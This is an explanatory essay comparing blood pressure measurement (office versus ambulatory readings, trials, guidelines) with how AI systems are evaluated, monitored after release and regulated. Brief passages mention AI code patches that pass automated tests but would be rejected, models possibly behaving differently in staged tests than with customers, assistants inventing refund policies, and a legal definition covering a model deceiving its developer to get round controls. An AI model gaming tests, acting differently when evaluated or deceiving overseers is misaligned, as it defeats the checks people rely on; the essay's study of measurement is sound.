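IDACO, the international database behind the ambulatory cut-offs, provides such data. In 2019 Yang and colleagues analysed data on 11,135 adults recruited from the general population in Europe, Asia and South America. Over a median follow-up of 13.8 years, 2,836 of them died and 2,049 had a cardiovascular event, meaning a cardiovascular death, a stroke, heart failure or a non-fatal coronary event.

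Yang and colleagues calculated hazard ratios for each 20 mm Hg of systolic pressure. By that measure, the 24-hour and night-time averages predicted outcomes clearly better than the office reading. But 24-hour averages vary less between people than office readings do, so 20 mm Hg is a relatively larger difference for the 24-hour average. The "per SD" columns convert the published figures to one standard deviation, the unit used in the Spanish study.

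| Systolic pressure | Standard deviation, mm Hg | Death, per 20 mm Hg | Death, per SD | Cardiovascular event, per 20 mm Hg | Cardiovascular event, per SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 23.0 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Daytime | 15.2 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 24-hour | 14.3 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Night-time | 15.5 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.27 |

The conversion is rough, but it makes the advantage of ambulatory readings much smaller. For deaths, the 24-hour average predicts only slightly better than the office reading, at 1.15 against 1.14, whereas the Spanish figures were 1.41 and 1.18. The advantage is clearer for cardiovascular events. After adjustment for the office reading, the hazard ratio for death per 20 mm Hg of 24-hour pressure was still 1.17, while the office reading's ratio fell to 1.05 after adjustment for the 24-hour average.

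The researchers then tested how much adding a second blood pressure reading improved predictions of who would die. A model with age, sex, smoking, cholesterol, diabetes and one blood pressure reading had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it would rank a random person who died above a random survivor 83% of the time. Adding 24-hour or night-time pressure to a model that already had another reading raised the AUC by 0.0013 to 0.0027, or 13 to 27 more correctly ranked pairs in every 10,000. The gain was larger for cardiovascular events, at 0.0031 to 0.0075.

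### How both results can be true

A reading that is "five times more informative" and one that improves the AUC by less than 0.01 can be the same reading. If risk scores are bell-shaped and equally spread among those who die and those who don't, then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where *d* is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a *d* of 1.35. A new measurement that is unrelated to everything already in the model, with hazard ratio *h* per standard deviation, raises *d*² by roughly (ln *h*)².

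Using the Spanish hazard ratio of 1.41 raises the AUC from 0.830 to about 0.838, while using the clinic ratio of 1.18 raises it to about 0.832. The much stronger Spanish association would therefore improve the AUC by less than 0.01, even with no overlap between blood pressure and age. Age provides most of the predictive power in such a model, so any blood pressure reading looks weak by comparison.

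The Spanish researchers compared blood pressure readings with one another, which is the comparison a doctor needs when deciding how to measure blood pressure. The AUC compares a reading with everything else a doctor knows, which is what an insurer needs when estimating who will die within ten years. The AUC also doesn't account for whether a cause can be treated, although doctors can treat high blood pressure and can't treat age.

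The arithmetic doesn't explain why the gap between office and ambulatory hazard ratios was so much wider in Spain. One possible reason is that the Spanish patients were included because doctors suspected hypertension, often after a high office reading. Selecting people this way narrows the range of office readings and brings in more people whose pressure happened to be high that day, and both effects weaken the link between office pressure and death. IDACO's participants were not selected this way. The Spanish analysis also estimated the effect of usual pressure, which tends to give larger ratios than a single measurement, and left out the lowest pressures.

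Treatment can also weaken the link between blood pressure readings and outcomes. In a European trial of older patients with high systolic pressure, ambulatory pressure at the start predicted later cardiovascular problems better than office pressure did in the placebo group, but neither reading was a significant predictor in the group that got drugs.

### Why the night reading does so well

The larger number of readings can't fully explain why an ambulatory average predicts outcomes better than an office reading. IDACO's participants had a median of 28 daytime readings and only 11 at night, yet the night-time average was the better predictor of death, so something about the conditions at night must also matter.

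Yang and colleagues suggest that night-time readings are easier to compare because sleeping patients are all lying still in much the same state. Many patients also take their tablets in the morning, so the tablets hide less of the underlying pressure by night. Illness could also raise night-time pressure, as sleep apnoea does, so the reading may partly be a sign of the illness.

The first of these explanations doesn't fit well with a simple analogy with AI. If it is right, the best reading in medicine is valuable partly because it is standardised, as conditions are in some ways more controlled when a patient is asleep than in a clinic. For an AI system, realism may be less useful than it seems if it adds a lot of variation unrelated to harm.

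### Treating patients by their ambulatory readings

A better predictor may not lead to better treatment. To find out whether ambulatory readings improve treatment, researchers have to give them to some doctors and withhold them from others.

A trial that Staessen and colleagues published in 1997 compared adjusting drugs by office pressure with adjusting them by ambulatory pressure in 419 patients with untreated hypertension. Doctors who used ambulatory pressure prescribed less medication, and their patients' blood pressure was about as well controlled. Huffman reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that the muscle of the heart's main pumping chamber, which thickens under long-standing high pressure, also changed by a similar small amount in both groups. The ambulatory group presumably needed less medication because some of the patients had white-coat hypertension.

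Hägglund, Svensson and colleagues (*Ambulatory blood pressure monitoring and blood pressure control*, 2020) tried the same idea in Stockholm with patients who had recently had a narrowed heart artery opened. The 200 patients who completed the study wore a monitor twice, about two months apart. At a visit in between, the cardiologist saw the first recording for half the patients and only the office reading for the rest.

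Overall, seeing the recordings didn't lower blood pressure. The main outcome, the average change in night-time pressure, was very slightly in the wrong direction. The patients' blood pressure was already well controlled, with 24-hour averages of 123/73 and 127/74 mm Hg in the two groups, so there was little room for improvement on average.

The average hid some differences between patients. Doctors who saw the recordings tended to raise doses for patients with high ambulatory pressure and cut them for patients with low ambulatory pressure. Doctors who didn't see them changed doses almost as often, but the changes were unrelated to the patient's ambulatory pressure. Among patients who started with high 24-hour pressure, 19 of 34 (56%) still had it at the end if the doctor had seen the recording, compared with 34 of 44 (77%) if the doctor had not.

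The researchers had planned that comparison in advance, but the *p*-value was 0.045 and the groups were small. The group with concealed recordings also had about twice as many people with diabetes, which may have made blood pressure in that group harder to control. The result is promising but not conclusive evidence that the recordings led to better decisions for the patients who needed a change.

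The extra reading should matter most in masked hypertension. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have now published the results of the Chinese trial that Asayama and colleagues were awaiting, in *Efficacy of antihypertensive treatment for target organ protection*. They enrolled 320 people who had masked hypertension at two visits a month apart and early signs of damage to the heart, arteries or kidneys. Half got blood pressure drugs, with doses adjusted using ambulatory readings, and half got matching placebos.

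| After 48 weeks | Drugs | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in 24-hour pressure, mm Hg | 10.1/6.4 | 1.3/1.0 |
| Patients with improvement in organ damage | 51.6% | 29.3% |

That is one extra patient improving for every four or five treated. Nearly a third of the placebo group improved without any drug, which shows why the trial needed a placebo group.

Most of the benefit came from a single measure, the stiffness of the arteries, and 97.5% of the patients had stiff arteries at the start. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that drugs that widen blood vessels can quickly reduce stiffness, so this measure may exaggerate the lasting benefit. Nobody died in either group, and a year is too short to show whether treatment prevents strokes or heart attacks. The maker of the main drug paid for the trial but had no part in its design or analysis.

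The trial shows that treating masked hypertension does some good, but every patient had ambulatory monitoring, so it didn't compare two ways of measuring. A larger trial, MASTER, makes that comparison in people with the masked pattern who already take blood pressure drugs. The plan was to randomise 1,240 patients to treatment guided by office or ambulatory readings, and to count deaths and cardiovascular events as well as organ damage. A copy of its registry entry, Tundra Space's *MASked-unconTrolled hypERtension Management*, last updated in March, gives December 2026 as the completion date.

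Studies in several countries provide strong evidence that ambulatory blood pressure predicts a patient's future health better than office blood pressure. The case for basing treatment on ambulatory readings is weaker, because these studies have not yet shown that patients live longer when doctors act on them.

### Exam scores and what people do with a chatbot

Few AI studies have checked a test score against anything that happens to users. One of the best is the randomised trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, in which accuracy was 95% for the models alone and 34% for people using them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two each of ten invented medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what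 to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot. People without a chatbot were better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of naming one 1.76 times those of chatbot users.

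Both the users and the models were at fault. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 of the opening messages left out important information. In one case, two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, far more often than users wrote one down at the end.

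Bean and colleagues also ran a small AI version of the check made in the blood pressure studies, testing whether two easier measurements could have predicted how people would fare. One was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The other used a language model to simulate patients consulting the same chatbots, in place of the human participants.

The exam scores were largely unrelated to the results with people. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching situation right. Simulated patients predicted these results little better. For the choice of action, each extra percentage point in the simulated patients' accuracy went with an extra 0.20 to 0.33 of a point for real people, depending on the model, compared with a full point if the prediction were perfect. For naming conditions, there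 was no relation.

A conversation with a simulated patient looks much more like real use than an exam does, so this shows the risk of judging a measurement by its appearance. The simulated patients were too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, either all ten chose correctly or all ten chose incorrectly, while real people given the same situation differed. OpenAI's replays had an advantage here because they used messages from real users.

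The study had only ten situations per model, so it could have missed a moderate relation. The participants were not ill, and a person with a real headache might describe it better or worry more about the answer. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, so the models are more than two years old and well behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

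### Choosing the right outcome

Raman and colleagues describe two other health studies in which models did well on one measure but less well on another. Hager and colleagues found that the performance of models that do well on medical licensing exams fell by up to 15% when they had to diagnose patients from real hospital records. Abaluck and colleagues gave a language model to health workers who decide which patients to test for malaria and other conditions. The model led the workers to rethink their decisions, and assessors preferred the notes written with its help, but the workers got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

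The second study is more worrying for anyone who hopes to check a benchmark against results in use, because the misleading evidence came from use. Real workers changed their minds, and the model would have looked like a success if the researchers had stopped there. In medicine, arterial stiffness may have the same weakness when it is used as a stand-in for strokes.

Raman and colleagues recommend first making the test conversations more like real ones and measuring how far performance drops, and only then running experiments on what people do with the answers. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) goes further and argues that benchmarks should only pick out candidates for such experiments, never justify a release. It points out that some health AI systems with modest scores have helped patients while others with strong scores have failed. This is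 a fair summary of a mixed record, but these examples can't show how well scores predict results in general. Measuring that would also require counting the systems whose scores correctly predicted the outcome.

### Patches that pass the tests

Software offers another comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of faults from real software projects, in which an automated grader runs tests to check whether each fix, called a patch, works. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch.

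For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of those. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR divided their acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68 to allow for strictness and disagreement among reviewers.

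Across the five models, the automated grader passed about 56% of attempts. The maintainers would have accepted about 21%, or a little over 30% after the correction. METR puts the corrected gap at 24 percentage points, so the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

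The test score also separated the newer models poorly. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, but in the maintainers' reviews GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the other two.

In the blood pressure comparison, this gap corresponds to an error in the cuff's measurement. The maintainers and the automated grader judged the same patches, so the models had no chance to behave differently between the two settings. More realistic tasks would not close the gap if the same automated tests still decided what counts as a success.

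The result is weaker evidence of what the models could achieve, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR also thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the 24-point figure may not hold for current systems. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test score, but not when it included only models that had led the field at their release.

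Benchmark tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests written to check one particular change, so a different but valid fix fails. In METR's small check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one of 27 faults. Too much leniency was therefore the bigger problem in METR's sample, but that may not be true of every coding benchmark.

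### What an AI cohort would need

None of these studies took both kinds of reading from the same systems and then recorded later harm, as the Spanish registry and IDACO did for patients. Bean and colleagues had test scores, but their outcome was an answer about an imaginary patient. METR had a maintainer's hypothetical decision and no record of what happened to the software afterwards. OpenAI compared replay forecasts with realised rates, but both are measurements of behaviour.

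In an AI cohort, the record of harm must not depend on the readings, just as a death register doesn't depend on how the doctor measured blood pressure. In OpenAI's study, one model graded both the forecasts and the real traffic, so any kind of misbehaviour it couldn't recognise would be missing from both, and the forecast would look accurate. Refunds a company had to pay, files users had to restore or injuries a hospital recorded would be better outcomes to measure, though someone would still have to establish that the AI system caused them.

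The next difficulty is sample size. With 11 systems, as in Sheahan and Carroll's comparison, a correlation between a reading and harm has to reach about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, while with 1,000 systems about 0.06 is enough. Fewer than 1,000 leading models exist, and they are often closely related, but many thousands of businesses use them. Two thousand shops with refund assistants could each run the same test questions with their own instructions in place, grade a random sample of conversations, and count how many customers lost money over the following year because the assistant invented a policy. Researchers could then put the test scores and conversation grades into one statistical model, as Staplin and colleagues did with the two blood pressure readings, and see which still predicted losses after accounting for the other.

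If owners acted on a bad audit result and prevented the harm, the result would later look like a false alarm, as a hospital alarm can when doctors respond to it. Researchers could record every fix and account for it, or they could use the Stockholm design and show the audit to a random half of the owners, telling all of them if the danger reached an agreed level. The second approach would also test whether seeing the audit improves owners' decisions.

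A study of shops would take a year or more, and by then many of them would have changed models. IDACO's researchers could follow people for more than a decade and still apply the results to new patients. In AI, the relation between each kind of reading and harm may not hold for newer models, and the only way to find out would be to repeat the study.

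## Choosing when to measure outside the test

Ambulatory monitoring predicts illness better than an office reading, but few doctors give every patient a monitor. Most measure everyone in the office and use that reading to decide who needs a second kind of measurement. AI developers and the businesses that use their models must also decide when to measure those models outside the test, though the trade-offs are different.

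### Screening in the office and confirming outside it

The US Preventive Services Task Force is an independent panel that advises American doctors on preventive care. Its *Hypertension in Adults* (2021) recommends office readings for all adults and, for those whose office pressure is high, out-of-office readings before treatment starts. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, is more specific. It tells doctors to offer ambulatory monitoring when clinic pressure is between 140/90 and 180/120, and to average at least 14 waking readings. NICE has a separate procedure for patients with higher pressures because some of them need urgent care.

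| Guideline | After a high office reading | After a normal office reading |
|---|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2021 | Confirm with ambulatory or home readings | Office reading again in one to five years, depending on age and risk |
| NICE | Offer ambulatory monitoring, or home readings if that is unsuitable | Clinic reading again within five years |
| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | Preferably confirm outside the office, otherwise repeat office readings | Office reading every year from age 40, and at least every three years before that |
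| American, 2025 | Confirm with ambulatory or home readings | Looking for masked hypertension "may be reasonable" |

The European row is based on *European Hypertension Guidelines* by Zeniodi, Tsaganos and colleagues (2026). They report that a rival European guideline from 2023 accepts high readings at two clinic visits as confirmation of hypertension and only encourages out-of-office readings. In *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*, Pastore, Bellagamba and colleagues (2025) call out-of-office measurement "pivotal, not optional" in both European guidelines, which seems too strong for the 2023 one.

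### What the second reading is worth

USPSTF pooled 15 studies in which 11,309 people had both office and ambulatory measurements. Office readings were 140/90 or higher in 54% of the people whose ambulatory pressure was high, and normal in 90% of the others. The 54% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 37% to 70%.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 adults have high ambulatory pressure. Office readings detect 162 of them and miss the other 138 (14% of all the adults), who have masked hypertension. Another 70 people (7%) have white-coat hypertension, meaning that their pressure is high in the office but normal on ambulatory measurement. USPSTF considers the US rates unknown, but gives similar estimates of 14% and 8%, based on international cohort data.

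The doctor now has 232 people with high office readings and can check them in several ways. The next table applies USPSTF's pooled accuracy figures to this group.

| Second measurement | Found, of 162 with high ambulatory pressure | Wrongly diagnosed, of 70 without it |
|---|---|---|
| More office readings | 130 | 32 |
| Home readings | 136 | 28 |
| Ambulatory monitoring | 162 | 0 |

Ambulatory monitoring gets a perfect score because the studies used it as the reference standard. A second ambulatory recording on another day would give a different result for some patients, so the score overstates the method's advantage.

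NICE also had to decide whether that advantage justified the cost. *Options for the diagnosis of high blood pressure in primary care* (Constanti, Boffa and colleagues, 2020) updated the economic model that NICE had first used in 2011. The model follows people after one raised reading, adds up the costs of diagnosis, drugs and later illness, and measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

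Ambulatory monitoring is the most expensive way to diagnose high blood pressure, yet it had the lowest total cost for men and women of every age in the model. Compared with more clinic readings, it saved between £21 and £186 a person, mostly because fewer people took drugs they didn't need. Health gains reached 0.037 QALYs, about two weeks of full health, for men aged 70. Home readings gave slightly better health than ambulatory monitoring only for women aged 40, at an extra cost of about £68,000 per QALY on the rounded figures, far above NICE's threshold of £20,000.

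These results are less certain than the consistent ranking suggests. The clinic figures came from three studies, in which the share of healthy people correctly cleared ranged from 20% to 98%. Every interval for the saving included zero, although ambulatory monitoring still had an 88 to 98% chance of being the best value in the model.

In the 2011 version, some younger people did better after being wrongly diagnosed with hypertension, because they were already on treatment when they later developed it. Otherwise, they would have waited years for another check. A false alarm can therefore be useful by accident if the next measurement is far off.

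### Who should get a monitor

The cardiologist Philip Greenland argued in 2019 that doctors should reserve 24-hour monitoring for people with suspected white-coat hypertension and people who report high blood pressure but have normal office readings, according to MDedge's *Ambulatory BP monitoring slightly better than in-office measures for predicting cardiovascular outcomes*. He said that office readings already predict cardiovascular outcomes well for the average patient and that the monitor adds little. Bryan Williams, who led the 2023 Spanish study, wants doctors to use ambulatory readings to confirm the diagnosis wherever they are available, the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre reports.

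Greenland and Williams disagree less than it seems, because Greenland was discussing forecasts of who will fall ill, and Williams was discussing whether to start a particular patient on drugs, possibly for life. Practical limits favour Greenland's position, since cost, inconvenience and short supply still restrict the use of monitors, as *Concordance between awake blood pressure on home and ambulatory blood pressure monitoring* notes.

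### The patients nobody checks

In the example of 1,000 adults, 768 have normal office readings and go home without a monitor, including all 138 people with masked hypertension. NICE's definition of hypertension also excludes these 138 people, because a diagnosis requires high pressure both in the clinic and outside it.

Castanon, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England*, estimate that about 4.2 million people aged 40 or over have high out-of-office pressure without knowing it. The current sequence could find about 2.9 million of them, leaving 1.3 million whose clinic readings are too low to lead to a second measurement. It would miss more than half of the undiagnosed people aged 85 or over. The 1.3 million is a modelled figure, because the study used an algorithm to predict ambulatory pressure from nurses' readings instead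 of measuring it.

The obvious remedy is to also monitor people with normal office readings. *Cost-Effectiveness of Masked Hypertension Screening and Treatment in US Adults* (Green, Shimbo and colleagues, 2022) simulated this for 100,000 Americans whose office pressure was just below the American cut-off.

| Compared with usual care | Ambulatory screening | Home screening |
|---|---|---|
| Started on drugs in the first year | 28.5% | 68.3% |
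| Heart attacks, strokes and similar events prevented, per 100,000 person-years | 14.3 | 20.5 |
| Extra serious side effects, per 100,000 person-years | 81.5 | 161.3 |
| Extra cost per person, over a lifetime | $1,076 | $1,046 |
| Effect on health | Gain, at $85,164 per QALY | Loss |

In the model, home screening prevented more heart disease but left people worse off overall, because home readings correctly cleared only 41% of people without masked hypertension. As a result, many healthy people took medication, and some were hospitalized with side effects. Most of the expense of screening comes from what doctors do afterwards. A $1,916 ambulatory device that serves 125 patients a year for five years costs about $3 a patient.

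The simulation also assumes that drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes in masked hypertension as well as they do in ordinary hypertension, which no trial has yet shown. This helps explain the cautious wording in the 2025 American guideline, in which Jones and colleagues give their strongest grade to confirming high readings and one of their weakest to looking for masked hypertension.

### Applying the choice to AI

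Doctors can defend not doing ambulatory monitoring on people with normal office readings partly because each recording takes up another patient's time. A developer can replay conversations once, and the result applies to everyone who will use the model. For a model with millions of users, this removes most of the economic argument for stopping after a good test score.

The thousands of businesses that use the same model, however, each have their own customers and instructions, so each needs its own measurement, as each patient does. Suppose the shop handles 520,000 conversations a year and grades 200 a week at £1 each, for £10,400 a year. If the assistant invents policies in 6% of conversations rather than the 2% found in testing, customers get 20,800 extra false promises a year, which cost the shop £104,000 at £5 each. The audit pays for itself if the chance of such a masked result is above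 about 10%, assuming the owner finds and fixes the problem early. A shop with a twentieth of the traffic would lose only £5,200, so it should grade far fewer conversations or share an audit with similar shops.

The severity of the possible harm matters as well as the test result.

| Situation | Next step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The test reveals a severe harm, such as leaking card details | Fix the system and test again before any release | Confirming the result on users could hurt them |
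| The test reveals a minor fault | Replay recent conversations | The test may exaggerate the fault, and no user sees the replayed answers |
| The test looks good and the model replaces one already in use | Replay, then monitor after release | The result may be masked, and past conversations are available |
| The test looks good but the product is new | Release it to a few users and grade every conversation | There is little relevant traffic to replay |
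| The test looks good and the system can delete files or spend money | Replay with simulated tools, then release with restricted permissions | A single mistake may be irreversible |

The first row resembles the American advice to promptly treat office pressures of 160/100 or more, because white-coat hypertension is rare at that level. The other rows are reasonable inferences from the evidence on replay and monitoring. No study has compared AI developers who follow such rules with those who don't.

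Who can carry out these steps depends on who holds the conversations. A model's developer has the most conversations but may have promised business customers not to read theirs. The shop can replay its own records through a new model, and it knows which refunds it paid. Outside auditors usually have only public collections such as WildChat, unless a developer gives them access to its conversations. An auditor could choose the random sample and the grader while the conversations stay on the developer's computers. The auditor would receive only the counts, and would still have to trust that the developer's list of conversations was complete.

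### Users bear the cost of learning from live use

An ambulatory cuff can bruise an arm or disturb sleep, but it doesn't cause strokes, because the patient already has the blood pressure it measures. When a company learns about an AI system's failure from live use, the failure has already affected somebody. In this respect, trials of new drugs are a closer comparison than any way of measuring blood pressure.

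The number of people harmed before a company notices depends on how much of the traffic it grades. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a company that grades every conversation must let about three cases happen, on average. This is true whether the failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations or once in 10 million, because a rarer failure simply takes longer to appear. If the company grades only a share *f* of conversations, the number becomes

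expected failures before a 95% chance of detection ≈ 3 / *f*

About 30 failures occur before the company notices if it grades 10% of conversations, and about 300 if it grades 1%. These numbers are higher if the grader misses some cases. The company should therefore grade a much larger share of conversations in a limited release than for an established product. Releasing a model to 1% of users and grading 1% of their conversations delays the harm but doesn't reduce the number of people hurt before the company notices.

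Replay avoids this risk because nobody receives the new model's answers. But it can't show what users would do with those answers, so some live exposure is unavoidable if the developer releases the model.

### When the failure is very rare

If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*np*</sup>

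Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The last column of the table assumes a grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000.

| Conversations graded | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |

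A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no cases, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. The shop would need about 58 years to collect 30 million conversations, so only a large developer could find the failure by sampling. Even then, somebody would have to separate three real cases from 3,000 false flags.

Seeing the failure once also gives little information about its rate. With three cases in 30 million conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 50 million to one in 3.4 million. Estimating it to within about 20% would take roughly 100 cases, or a billion conversations at the observed rate.

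Evaluators can get round some of this by creating the conditions in which the failure is likely. Suppose the assistant leaks card details only when a customer pastes in another person's order, and does so once in 1,000 such conversations. About 3,000 staged runs would then give a 95% chance of seeing it. If one real conversation in 10,000 contains such a paste, the leak occurs at a rate of

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

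The first factor is easy to measure, because a sample of a million conversations would contain about 100 pastes. But the calculation covers only the route to failure that somebody thought to test, so it gives a minimum for the total rate. That minimum is reliable only if the model behaves the same way in the staged runs as it does with customers.

### Stress tests

Ambulatory monitoring is a poor model for this kind of search because it records only what happens in ordinary life. The exercise electrocardiogram is a better one. It records the heart's electrical activity while a patient works increasingly hard on a treadmill or bicycle. Narrowed arteries may supply the heart with enough blood at rest but too little during exercise, so a resting recording can miss them.

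Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) make this comparison in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, although they named their method, AI-MASLD, after a liver disease. They gave seven language models medical cases in clean and harder versions. Some of the harder versions added irrelevant details, slang or emotional language, and others put events out of order. In one set, the patient contradicted the evidence, for instance by denying drinking when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol.

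The models performed similarly on the clean cases. Five of the seven judged the urgency of 39 out of 40 cases correctly, and all seven found between 92.5% and 95% of the important facts. With irrelevant details added, their scores on an index of how well they extracted information varied widely, from 0.64 for a small model further trained on medical texts to 4.98 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 did less well when patients contradicted the evidence. It abandoned 27% of the judgements it had got right on the clean cases, compared with 6% for DeepSeek and 50% for the small medical model. A model can therefore perform well under one kind of stress and badly under another, so a single stress score would not show a hospital which kinds a model handles badly.

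The index itself needs caution. Shen and colleagues define it as

recall × purity / log<sub>10</sub>(length of answer + 1)

where recall is the share of important facts found, purity is the share of extracted facts that were correct, and length is in tokens (words or parts of words). Recall and purity can't exceed 1, so the index can't exceed about 3.3 even for a one-token answer. Values near 5 must include a multiplier that the formula leaves out.

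They also describe a compressed model that rarely changed its judgements but scored only 1.06 on the index, and they conclude that it was too impaired to react to stress. Similarly, a normal treadmill result is uninformative if the patient stops before the heart has to work hard. Their count, however, included only reversals of correct judgements, so a model with few reversals mostly kept giving the right answer. This model may have listed facts badly and still judged well.

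Clinicians at one institution invented the cases, each kind of stress had only 40 cases, and an AI model graded the answers. Shen and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that their scores predict patient outcomes. Stress tests also need containment. A hospital runs a treadmill test with staff and emergency equipment in the room, whereas UK AISI's July 2026 test left models connected to the live internet.

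### What the law requires after release

AI laws increasingly require companies to act on harm that occurs in use. Most require companies to report individual incidents, but few require them to find out how often a failure happens.

| Law | What the company must do after release | Must it measure a rate? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | It must monitor performance, but the Act sets no sample size or method |
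| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Track and report serious incidents without undue delay | No |
| US rules on medical devices | Report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Not in general |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

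The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring deployment monitoring. Article 72 obliges providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to actively gather performance data throughout the system's life. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The shop's refund assistant is not on the high-risk list, so Article 72 wouldn't apply to it.

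The US FDA can order studies of particular medical devices after they reach the market, but it doesn't routinely require makers to measure an AI device's accuracy in use. Draft guidance from January 2025 encourages makers to plan for such monitoring, but such guidance isn't binding, even when final.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both deal with the developers of the most powerful models and the most serious harms. Under California's law, a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer may have to report behaviour in use that would be exempt in such a test.

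A duty to report incidents is useful for rare disasters, where one case justifies action and a precise rate would come too late. It reveals very little about common faults. An assistant that misleads 6% of its customers about refunds may never cause anything that counts as a serious incident, and you can't calculate a rate from the number of reports without also knowing the number of conversations.

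Incident reporting can also discourage measurement. A developer that grades a tenth of its traffic will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints, and will look worse in public records even if its model is safer. Requiring developers to measure would reduce this problem if the rule specified how many interactions to grade, how to choose them and how to check the grader. NICE sets a similar minimum for ambulatory blood pressure, requiring at least 14 waking readings before a doctor can use the average.
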